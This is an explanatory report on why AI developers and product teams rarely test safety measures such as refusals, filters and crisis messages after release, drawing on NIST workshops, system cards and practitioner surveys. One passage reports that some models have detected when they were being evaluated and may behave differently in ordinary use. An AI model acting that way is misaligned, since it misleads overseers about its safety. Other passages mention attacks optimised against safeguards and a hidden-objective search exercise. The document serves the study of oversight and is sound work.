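# Why AI developers often do not test safety measures after release

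## What it means to test a safety measure after release

A safety measure is anything that someone adds to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or to the way it operates, to prevent harm. Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually include some. For example, a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write replies. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, put a filter around it, ban accounts that abuse it, or show a crisis line number to users who write about suicide. A safety measure meant to stop deliberate misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon, is also a safeguard.

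A post-deployment evaluation is a planned test, done after release, of whether a safety measure works. Developers do much of their safety testing before release, which leaves open whether a measure still works once the public is using the product. Aviation has a counterpart in safety assurance, which checks whether controls on known hazards work in service.

"Release" also needs a definition, because companies seldom open a product to everyone at once. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters at least partial working operation. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of live users and compares the results. By the NIST definition, such a test takes place after release,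 even if it comes before the official launch.

### Capability, presence and effect

Published safety documents answer several different questions, which are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, is the safety document for a model launched in May 2026. OpenAI gave its models 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, and all the models beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. This result shows what the models can do. OpenAI therefore treated the new model as highly capable in biology and applied its biological safeguards, which shows that a safety measure is present. Neither fact shows what share of dangerous requests from real users get past the safeguards. Only evidence from the safeguards in operation can show whether they work in use.

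Even a direct test of safe behaviour can leave out parts of the product that people use. OpenAI ran the card's tests for disallowed content on the model alone, without ChatGPT's other protections. This is sensible because OpenAI wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standard before other layers help. But those layers may catch failures that the test finds in the model, and a filter may have stopped working in the product even though the model passes.

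### Testing and monitoring

Monitoring is the continuing collection of data on a system in use, such as how many conversations a filter flags, how many accounts the company bans, and how many users complain. Rao and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement after release, including evaluation. Practitioners at NIST's 2025 workshops described obstacles to all such measurement, from cost to a shortage of experts. The narrower sense is more useful here because a company can collect a great deal of data without learning whether its safety measures work. A test starts from a claim about the measure, for instance that it catches 95 of every 100 risky conversations, and requires an independent way of knowing which conversations were risky.

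Company policies do not always distinguish monitoring after release from testing the safety measures themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores safety frameworks, the documents developers publish to explain which risks they test for and how they respond to the results. One framework allowed for updating safety measures in response to monitoring after release, but the assessors noted that this did not necessarily involve measuring how well those measures work. A company could follow such a policy by reacting to incidents without ever learning how much its filter misses.

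Suppose that users of a chatbot have 1,000 conversations a week that show a real risk of self-harm. At launch, the chatbot's safety measure flags 950 of them and shows those users a crisis message. The developer then updates the model. The next week, there are again 1,000 risky conversations, but the measure flags only 800, so the number without a crisis message rises from 50 to 200.

Weekly flags on the developer's dashboard have dropped from 950 to 800. Fewer users may be in trouble, or the measure may be catching a smaller share of risky conversations. If it still caught 95%, 800 flags would mean that risky conversations had fallen to about 842. The count alone cannot show how much each has changed, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the measure did not flag and count the misses.

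Misses are hard to measure because they are rare. If the chatbot in the example handles a million conversations a week, about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations is a miss at launch, and about one in 5,000 after the update. A reviewer who reads 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations would find, on average, 0.5 misses at launch and two after the update, a difference too small to conclude much from. With 100,000 conversations, the averages would be 5 and 20. Chance would rarely produce that gap, but someone would have to read all those conversations or trust another program to do it.

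False alarms make the loss even harder to see. If the measure also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, the dashboard total falls from 10,940 to 10,790, or 1.4%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so the rarity in the example is realistic.

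A cheaper approach is to keep a fixed set of risky conversations and run every new version of the system on it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, recommends pairing such a set with a fresh one that reflects changed conditions, and offers a simple statistic for the drift between one version and the next:

$$D = P(a(x) \neq b(x))$$

Here *x* is a request picked at random from the test set, and *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the old and new versions' outcomes for it, such as answering or declining. *D* is the probability that the two versions produce different outcomes for the same request. If a tester replays the same 1,000 invented conversations through both versions, *D* is at least 0.15, because at least 150 outcomes changed. It could be as high as 0.25, if the new version caught all 50 of the old misses but missed 200 conversations that the old one had flagged.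 *D* does not measure whether the changes are improvements, so someone ought to read the conversations whose outcomes changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes both kinds of test. The company runs offline evaluations on deliberately difficult conversations, and it takes online measurements of live use during A/B tests and after launch. The early online results had wide error bars because bad replies were rare and the A/B tests were small.

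Offline and online tests can also disagree. On OpenAI's standard offline self-harm test, the score is the share of replies without disallowed content. It rose from 0.836 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.878, a further drop too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledged the drop from GPT-5.2 but reported no increase in undesirable self-harm replies in online experiments, and said the company would investigate the disparity. Both results may be right, because the offline test concentrates on worst cases, which would seldom come up in a small online experiment.

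Developers do some testing after release and publish some of the results. After an update to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, OpenAI estimated from live traffic that the rate of replies falling short of its standards had fallen by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. This fully qualifies as a post-deployment evaluation, although OpenAI graded its own replies by its own definitions and published the reductions without the underlying rates.

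OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds an offline comparison of the August release and the October update on two new tests that OpenAI wrote. The August release scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the October update scored 0.926 and 0.976. The tests drew on cases that existing models handled badly, so the low scores do not show how the model performs in ordinary use. The August launch results could not have revealed the weakness, because the tests did not yet exist.

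### Why a measure can stop working

The measure in the invented example weakened after a model update, and researchers have seen this happen in real models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuning (further training on new examples) weakened a model's safety training even though all the examples were harmless. Developers can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists changes to filters, tools, the routing of requests between models, and the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

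Updates can change a model's refusal rate in either direction. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares older and newer releases from several developers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. Counting refusals is a poor substitute for reading the replies, because a model that refuses less often is not necessarily less safe. It may give a harmless answer where an older one declined.

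A system that nobody has changed can still meet conditions that its testers did not foresee. New users may describe distress in words that the test conversations did not contain. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) points out that performance may change in a new setting, or when someone connects the system to a tool such as a web browser. Tools also make mistakes more serious. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that a small misreading can then alter data or change permissions, where before it would only have produced a wrong sentence.

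Long conversations are particularly hard to test. Kasneci and Kasneci describe systems that look safe when a tester judges one reply at a time but fail over a longer exchange, because harmful intent can emerge gradually. OpenAI, which had already acknowledged problems with long conversations in ChatGPT, wrote in 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across messages or appear within otherwise ordinary chat. If a chatbot has a memory, misleading content from one conversation can also reappear in a later one as if it were established fact.

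People who want to get around a safeguard learn from using it, and a refusal can hint at what to try next. A test before release covers only the attacks its designers thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards during deployment as imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them.

Sometimes the original test was misleading, and the measure has not weakened since. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Sampling real conversations partly avoids this problem because there is no test for the model to recognise.

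### Who could run the test

The model's developer is in the best position to test a safety measure after release. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has the model, the filter settings, the update history and the conversation logs of its own chatbot. It can sample unflagged conversations and compare versions on live users. It knows much less about what happens in products that other companies build on its model.

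Those products belong to product teams, which see their own users and conversations but usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a developer can change the model, its safety policies and the infrastructure behind the API without any visible change to the API itself. It proposes that product teams run their own tests and block any update that fails them. Teams also cannot just rely on the developer's results, because the same model can have different safeguards on different services. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API for the same model lacks.

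A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's systems or safety practices, can send test conversations through an API but generally cannot read real ones or look inside a closed model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none let outsiders verify that the system now in service is the one in a published evaluation. Six developers' terms of service restricted benchmarking or had clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it. An evaluator who replayed the 1,000 invented conversations every month might detect the fall from 950 to 800, but could not tell which component had changed or how many people it affected.

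A regulator would need the power to demand the missing data, and Stein and Dunlop (2024) found that governments mostly lacked the power to obtain information on how people use AI systems. They also found that companies had declined some requests to share it voluntarily. They add that users and other affected people hold relevant information too. In the self-harm example, the chat logs might show that a crisis message appeared but not whether the person called the number.

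### What the public record can establish

Outsiders know little about how often developers run such tests. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish release notes, but only two use them to flag changes relevant to safety. The study scored only what companies disclose, not their internal practice. Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and six documented substantial re-testing at major releases, so the lack of published tests for smaller updates is weak evidence that developers neglect them. OpenAI has reported results for individual updates, in an August 2026 table with separate safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and for its May and June updates.

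The detailed examples also come disproportionately from OpenAI, which had the highest raw disclosure score in that study, so they may not be typical of the industry. Companies also have a reason to withhold bad results, because one that reports a drop in a self-harm score looks worse than a competitor that reports nothing. When a developer publishes no results for a safety measure after launch, an outsider cannot tell whether it ran no tests or kept the results private.

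## The NIST workshops of 2025: obstacles reported by practitioners

People who run or study AI systems can describe some of what the public record leaves out. In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, held three online workshops to ask what hinders monitoring. Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026, along with excerpts from 87 papers. Many of the complaints apply to much more than tests of safety measures.

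### How NIST collected the complaints

The first two workshops were by invitation. One had 33 staff from federal agencies, and the other had 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The third workshop, for members of the NIST AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the appendix of the NIST report gives a total of more than 250.

CAISI staff took notes, saved the chat and collected written comments in shared documents, but did not record the sessions, so the quotations, all anonymous, are near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Rao and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed.

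The reviewers sorted what people want to monitor into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Testing safety measures is not a separate category. A check on the self-harm measure in the earlier example would probably fall under function, and a check on a filter for weapons requests under security. The obstacles that affect all six categories fall into five groups: methods and tools, visibility, pace of change, incentives and culture, and resources.

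About 84 of the 157 people at the third workshop described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, 39 as third-party evaluators and 24 as providers of computing or model hosting, and they could choose more than one role. The NIST report mentions model developers among the participants, but its count by role has no category for them. A complaint about money or staff may therefore come from a university or a federal agency, and may not apply to a frontier developer.

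The workshop attendees presumably thought monitoring was worth doing, and companies with no interest in it are unlikely to have sent anyone. CAISI also asked mainly about gaps, barriers and concerns, so attendees had little occasion to describe tests that went well. It did not measure how common or serious each obstacle is. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the report's main contribution is documenting the challenges and the experts' views.

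*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common each obstacle is, by counting how many of 94 academic and practitioner sources reported it. Difficulty tracing a fault to its cause appeared in 31 sources, and gaps in organisation and skills in 30. Unavailable ground truth (an independent record of the right answer) and poorly chosen alert thresholds appeared in 15 each, privacy in 10, missing standards in 9 and cost in 8. The review covers machine learning of every kind, and 39 of its sources are websites for monitoring tools, whose makers have a reason to emphasise problems that their products solve. Even so, the low count for cost is a reason not to assume that money is the main obstacle.

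### No agreed way to test

One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." To check whether the self-harm measure still works, a team must decide which conversations count as risky and whether to score single replies or whole exchanges. Without a standard, each team decides for itself. Another attendee complained that their organisation could not build a shared monitoring tool because every use case had its own way of calculating metrics. Each new product then needs its own test, and the results are hard to compare with those for earlier products.

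Test results are harder to interpret because they vary by chance. The score depends partly on which conversations are chosen for the test, and the model can answer the same message differently each time. If a measure catches 95% of risky conversations, tests on fresh samples of 1,000 will usually give a score between about 93.6% and 96.4%. A fall to 94% could therefore easily be chance, though a fall to 80% would stand out. One attendee said that practitioners ignore this kind of uncertainty.

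Attendees also asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market. Most have not been publicly assessed. Naveed and colleagues found that, of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and only nine had one in live production. Most of the unevaluated claims came from vendors' websites. A team that buys such a tool to monitor its safety measure would have to test the tool too.

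Research priorities may explain part of the shortage. For *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) searched the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences. Among the papers they tagged as work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), about 58–64% dealt with training. Only 5–8% dealt with controls that operate while a system runs, such as output filters, permission checks and sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer. They put the overall ratio of training papers to runtime papers at 8–12 to one.

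That supports the practitioners' complaint only indirectly, because Ng and colleagues counted work on controls, not tests of them. A paper proposing a new filter counts as deployment work even if nobody has tried the filter on real users, and a paper on how often trained refusals fail in live use might count as training work. The counts are also keyword-based estimates, since several of the conference lists were incomplete when the team retrieved them. Ng and colleagues also argue for the kind of control they find neglected. They add that several well-known filters and guardrails appeared mainly in technical reports and product documentation, so some of the imbalance may reflect where people publish.

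*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to deployment-stage issues such as bias declined. It is therefore plausible that testers will find more ready-made methods for use before release than after it.

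### Who can see what

A test requires conversations and some knowledge of the system that produced them, and different parties often hold these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for assessment after release: where and how people use a model, what happens inside particular applications, and what incidents and effects follow. The developer may have some of the information about use, a product team may know what happens inside its application, and a hospital or a family may know about the incidents and effects. One attendee said of applications from outside suppliers that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data".

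A company that has built a tutoring app on a developer's model may want to share conversations with the developer but be unable to, because its logs contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, or because it has promised its customers privacy. An employer has a similar problem when staff use AI services through personal accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no logs to sample.

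Limited access can also cause evaluators to miss what they are testing for. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This was a research exercise, not a test of a product in use, but a third-party evaluator who can only send messages to a released model is limited in much the same way.

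### Time

Attendees spoke of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" while ensuring that they could monitor each new feature and that it complied with their policies. A product team's vendor is often the developer of the underlying model, and the team has no say in the release schedule. If the team needs six weeks to collect, label and review conversations, and the developer updates the model every four, the tested version will have been replaced by the time the results are ready. The team can run a smaller test to keep up, but it will detect only larger drops. The May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant show that real schedules can be this tight.

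Getting permission for a test can take longer than running it. One attendee said that approval for a study can take months, even if the study is exempt from the rules on human-subjects research, and that new employees face similar delays before they can start. Rao and colleagues class these delays as an administrative burden, under organisational culture.

The complaint about slow approval concerns field studies, which observe people using a system. Only a field study could show whether users who saw a crisis message called the number. Replaying invented conversations through a new version of the chatbot involves no human subjects, so slow approval is a poor reason to skip it. It is unclear whether the attendee worked for a company, a university or an agency. OpenAI's A/B tests on live users suggest that a developer can run studies faster on its own product.

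Attendees noted that some measurements need long-term tracking. Emotional reliance on a chatbot is probably one example, since it may build up over months. By then the developer may have changed the model several times, so a researcher who finds that users have become more dependent cannot easily tell whether the cause was the latest version, an earlier one, or the passage of time.

Human reviewers are another bottleneck. A successful product can gain users much faster than its owner can hire people to read conversations. Attendees asked how to combine human review with automatic grading, in which a second language model scores the replies. Automatic grading is fast, but someone has to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements, and again whenever the grading model changes. Otherwise a fall in the score might come from the grader rather than the product.

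### Incentives and culture

One attendee said AI developers and companies have a "move fast and break things" mindset, even where mistakes have serious consequences. Another said customers have to want monitoring, or they have no reason to pay for it. A test before launch can affect whether a product ships, but after launch the product is already earning money, and a bad result means repairs or awkward questions. Attendees also said developers face few requirements to worry about harm to other people.

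Incentives can also distort the tests that developers do run. Attendees brought up Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it. A team rewarded by its managers for flagging many conversations can raise the number by flagging more harmless ones. Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. This may be why dashboards tend to show flagged conversations and not the harmful ones that went unflagged.

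Bad results may stay inside the company. Attendees complained that nobody has much incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. One asked how outsiders could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there are so many failures. These are claims about other people's motives, and the comments are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone from a developer made or confirmed them.

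The most direct statement that organisations are failing to monitor came from an attendee, who pointed out that people can produce sexual abuse imagery of children by fine-tuning a model further down the supply chain. The attendee said that many organisations do not monitor for this. The comment includes no names of these organisations and no estimate of how many there are.

### Cost and scarce expertise

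Attendees said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. One saw two possible solutions, either "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical" or getting companies to agree to pay more. Rao and colleagues give no figures for these costs, so it is hard to judge which tests organisations cannot afford.

Human review is labor-intensive. Reading the 100,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier example, at one minute each, would take one person about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work. Replaying a fixed set of conversations takes less work but reveals less about what real users are writing.

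Attendees singled out "lengthy agentic tasks" as a strain on resources. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One reply may be enough to test whether a chatbot refuses a request, but to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, testers may have to set up a realistic environment, let the agent finish the task and check the record of everything it did. One run of each task is seldom enough, because the agent may take different steps next time. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models, or higher running costs, to keep agents open to monitoring.

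There has been more progress on cost than on skills. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 14 sources offered ways of making monitoring cheaper, such as sampling conversations or using a smaller model as the grader, though only eight reported cost as a problem. Thirty sources reported gaps in organisation and skills, but only ten offered ways to address them. A small product team might still find even a cheap test too expensive. A frontier developer can afford to pay reviewers, so cost is probably not the reason if it does not test a measure.

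On competence, attendees said it was difficult to hire qualified experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough qualified people could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". For example, a team with no testing specialist may build its test set from conversations that its filter flagged, because they are the easiest to find. The filter will do well on this set, which contains none of the conversations it missed. If managers take the high score as proof that the filter works, the organisation may be worse off than if it had run no test, because nobody will look any further.

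Hiring one machine-learning engineer would not necessarily solve this, because a good test of the self-harm measure needs someone who understands sampling, someone who knows how the product works, and preferably a clinician who can recognise veiled signs of suicide risk. The papers that Rao and colleagues cite on this point discuss federal agencies that lack the capacity to oversee algorithms, and security teams that may be unable to recognise an attack on an AI system. They are better evidence about organisations that use or oversee AI than about the companies that train it.

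A company may also employ people who could test a filter but never make it anyone's job. Workshop attendees asked several times who should do the monitoring, and the workshops did not settle it. Naveed and colleagues put missing skills in the same category as unclear responsibility and divided ownership, so their count of 30 does not show how often a lack of experts was the problem.

### Obstacles that more staff would not remove

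Some of the difficulties would remain even in a company with plenty of money and experts. The hardest to overcome is the lack of ground truth. A reviewer can judge whether a message sounds suicidal but cannot know what its writer intended. Testers may learn the outcome late or never, and a successful safety measure can change it. If a crisis message persuades someone to get help, no harm follows, and the case may look like a false alarm in the records. Testers can use a substitute, such as agreement among several clinicians who read the same conversation, but they then have to assess how closely it tracks the real risk.

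Privacy limits how companies can review conversations, and adding reviewers could make the problem worse because more strangers would read intimate exchanges. One attendee asked how to establish a system's reliability from its logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Companies can work with summaries instead. Anthropic's Clio, for example, reports patterns in how people use its Claude models across many conversations, though Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that more users are writing about distress, but not which of those conversations the safety measure missed. Removing names does not fully solve the problem either, because the content itself can be sensitive.

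Attendees also asked whether anyone had established baselines, and they wanted thresholds at which a change would trigger a review or a correction. Suppose the share of risky conversations caught falls from 95% to 92%. If nobody has decided in advance how large a drop is too large, the people who would have to fix the measure can argue that this one is tolerable. Strict thresholds have a drawback too, because frequent alarms over small changes teach engineers to ignore them. The lack of agreed thresholds makes results hard to compare between companies, but it is a weak reason for a company not to test at all, because the company can choose its own threshold without waiting for an industry standard.

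An attendee said it was unclear what the plan is when someone detects an anomaly, or "what to do with that information". Others asked who is responsible for fixing the problem and who has the power to act. For the self-harm measure, the choices might include restoring the previous model, lowering the filter's threshold or sending more conversations to human reviewers. If no one has the authority to do any of these, the product will stay the same even if a test finds the fault.

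NIST has since started to work on this. On 14 May 2026, it held another workshop, with more than 400 participants, about responding to AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, these participants also wanted visibility into deployed systems, clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also discussed how investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system's output varies.

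NIST and two other federal agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices cover agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so they offer little help to a company whose released chatbot has begun to miss more conversations about suicide. NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunction, which could cover this case.

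## Surveys and interviews of teams that build AI products

The NIST workshops brought together academics, officials and suppliers, so the participants' complaints cannot show what any one kind of company does. In published studies, researchers do not appear to have asked developers whether they test their safety measures after release and, if not, why. They have instead asked teams how they test AI products in general, how they deal with failures, or whether they monitor systems in use, so the evidence on safety measures is indirect.

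*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work. Most of what outsiders know about these teams therefore comes from what their members say they do, and people who skip a test have some reason not to mention it. Deng and colleagues found that awareness had grown and the work had become more routine, but that practitioners often still lacked expertise, training and support from their organisations.

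### How many teams test or monitor after release

A widely repeated claim is that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, monitor their AI systems in production. Williams and Scurrell (2026), for example, use both figures in *The Watchtower Imperative* to argue that developers' internal evaluations are not enough. The figures come from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025). Its sponsor was Pacific AI, which MultiLingual's *Pacific AI Releases 2025 AI Governance Survey Results* (2025) describes as a company focused on AI governance in healthcare and regulated sectors. Such a company benefits if readers conclude that governance is weak, although Gradient Flow refers readers to a statement of its editorial independence.

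The survey ran online from February to May 2025 and drew 351 responses through the two companies' newsletters, industry partners and advertising. Gradient Flow based most of its analysis on the 316 respondents whose organisations had an active interest in generative AI. Of these, 48% said their organisation monitored AI in production. But only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, so some respondents were presumably counting other kinds of AI. Organisations with no AI in production had nothing to monitor, which would lower the 48% figure.

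The 9% figure for small firms is unusable because Gradient Flow gives 29% for small companies later in the same report and does not explain the difference. The 48% figure does not measure how many organisations test their safety measures either, because a firm could answer yes whether it tracks the accuracy of its sales forecasts or samples the conversations its self-harm filter did not flag.

For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) invited 50 AI product companies linked to a start-up accelerator to take a survey, and 27 responded between December 2025 and January 2026. Six of the 27 (22.2%) fed the results of A/B tests back into their products, most of them operating at scale. Three (11.1%) relied entirely on user feedback after release. Eight were still at the concept or internal pilot stage, so some had no public users to run a live test on.

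Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied downstream developers, who build software on models that someone else has trained. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, they interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners, and classified 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. In the 16 analysed interviews, 14 developers described testing a model for failures, but only seven described monitoring its inputs and outputs once it was in use.

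The survey cannot show whether that pattern holds more widely. To keep the questionnaire short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. This excluded monitoring and the use of filters, each of which only seven had mentioned. The survey did ask about collecting users' feedback on AI failures. This practice had the lowest average of any in the survey, 2.86 on a four-point scale, and 12.8% of the 86 respondents said they never did it. Some interviewees who worked on open-source software released it "as is" and rarely went back to the feedback.

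Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Seventeen collected feedback at some stage, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Several doubted that the buttons were much use. One, who worked on legal research software, said that a simple signal could not show which of several possible failures had occurred.

User feedback is particularly weak evidence of whether a safety measure works. Someone who writes about suicide and sees no crisis message may not know that the chatbot should have shown one. Someone who gets past a filter on weapons advice has good reason not to report it. A company that hears only from its users may therefore learn a lot about false alarms, which annoy people, and very little about cases where the measure should have triggered but didn't.

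Some evidence also suggests that companies do more than they publish. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who make safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring method), four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants said that their own safety evaluations used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, along with user logs and feedback, instead of published benchmarks. User logs exist only once a product has users, so at least some of this work probably takes place after release. Five interviews cannot show how common this work is, and Li and colleagues did not ask specifically about testing safety measures already in use.

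### Who does the testing, and with what

In the survey by Lu and colleagues, 19 of the 27 start-ups had developers test the product as a side task, and only five had dedicated testers. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Another nine relied on a few "golden samples", examples that someone checks by hand, and three had a structured set of test data with automatic scoring.

When a company tests a safety measure on only a few examples, chance can hide a large fall in the share it catches. Suppose a company keeps 20 risky conversations and runs them through its self-harm measure after each update. A measure that has fallen to catching 80% of such conversations will still catch 18 or more about one time in five, while one that catches 95% will catch 18 or fewer about one time in four. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 18 about whether its measure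 catches 80% or 95%.

The companies seem to be aware of the problem. Seventeen (63.0%) reported low confidence after each update that the new version was better, and two more reported none. The question was about the product as a whole, not its safety measures, but a company that cannot tell whether an update has improved its product probably cannot tell whether it has weakened the product's refusals.

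Only four of the 27 companies named safety or compliance risks among their main technical challenges, compared with 16 that named unstable or inconsistent output. Most of the companies sell to other businesses, so their products may carry less risk than a public chatbot. They also may not have looked for safety failures, and the survey results don't show whether they did. Lu and colleagues used the survey to argue for their own benchmark and method of building tests, so they had an interest in finding a need for them.

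Many teams start by judging a system on their own impressions. In a study by van der Maden and colleagues, 12 of the 19 practitioners began with "vibe checks", informally trying out a system to see whether its answers felt right. One, who worked on a creative writing assistant, ran the same kind of prompt for many characters and scored each answer out of ten in a large spreadsheet, but still described the result as based on vibes.

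Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. This is persuasive for qualities such as humour or tone, where no number captures what users care about, but much less so for rare failures. In the earlier example, about one unflagged conversation in 20,000 was a miss, so a team that tries a few dozen prompts is unlikely to find one.

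Teams also seem to test less for misuse, which is what safeguards are meant to stop. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 27% of respondents gave low priority to testing for misuse and exploitation, compared with 16% for testing how the model itself behaved. Yet malicious use featured in 27.7% of the 874 incidents, and irresponsible or unintended use in 30.9%. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse. They may be right, but the database is a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens, because it consists of incidents that people noticed and submitted, usually with news coverage. It also does not show whether the companies involved had tested anything.

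### The reasons teams give

In a survey by Gradient Flow, 45% of respondents said pressure to get products to market held back AI governance, making it the most common answer. The share was 56% among technical leaders, such as engineering managers and directors. The next most common answers were a lack of budget or resources (34%) and a lack of internal knowledge (33%). Small firms mentioned budget more often (40%), while large firms mentioned knowledge more often (42%). These answers are about governance as a whole, including policies and staff training, so they do not explain why any particular company skipped a test.

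In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% of downstream developers agreed that a lack of people was a challenge in dealing with AI failures, and 74% said the same of money and time. However, respondents tended to agree with every challenge listed. The average ratings for all 11 fell between 3.72 and 4.26 on a five-point scale, so their ranking does not mean much.

The questionnaire's list of challenges may have influenced the answers. Only two of the 16 interviewees brought up the lack of systems for monitoring AI in use, but 85% of survey respondents agreed that it was a challenge when the questionnaire suggested it. Respondents may have recognised a real problem that they would not have thought of themselves, but their agreement is weak evidence that the problem stopped anyone from testing.

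Another reason is trust in the supplier. Half of the interviewees relied on other companies to have taken precautions against failures, and often trusted a model because of who made it. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." This trust may save effort, but nobody does the testing inside the product if the model's developer leaves it to the product team and the product team assumes the developer has done it.

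### When a team has a result but cannot use it

Some teams do test but find that the results do not help them. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and 17 of their 19 interviewees described it. The interviews took place between February and May 2025 with people who build products on existing models in fields including healthcare, law and education.

When a team measures its product's answers and gets a bad result, which may be a number or a comment from a user, it wants to fix the product. But each answer depends on the model, the standing instructions, the settings that control randomness, and often a retrieval system, which finds relevant documents and passes them to the model. The team cannot tell from the result which part is at fault, so it does not know what to change.

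One team asked a range of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman said it seemed patronising. The team had not noticed this but accepted her account of her experience. It still had to guess whether to change the tone of the instructions, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

A number is not necessarily easier to act on. Another interviewee said a poor result came from "the combination of these six things", and finding the cause meant developing a separate set of tests. A team that has changed six parts at once can reverse each change in turn and repeat the test. At 1,000 conversations per test, it would have to score 6,000 results, and the cause may still be unclear if two of the changes produce the same fault. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore recommend changing one thing at a time and recording its effect. A product team can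 do this with its own changes, but it cannot restore the old model if the developer has withdrawn it.

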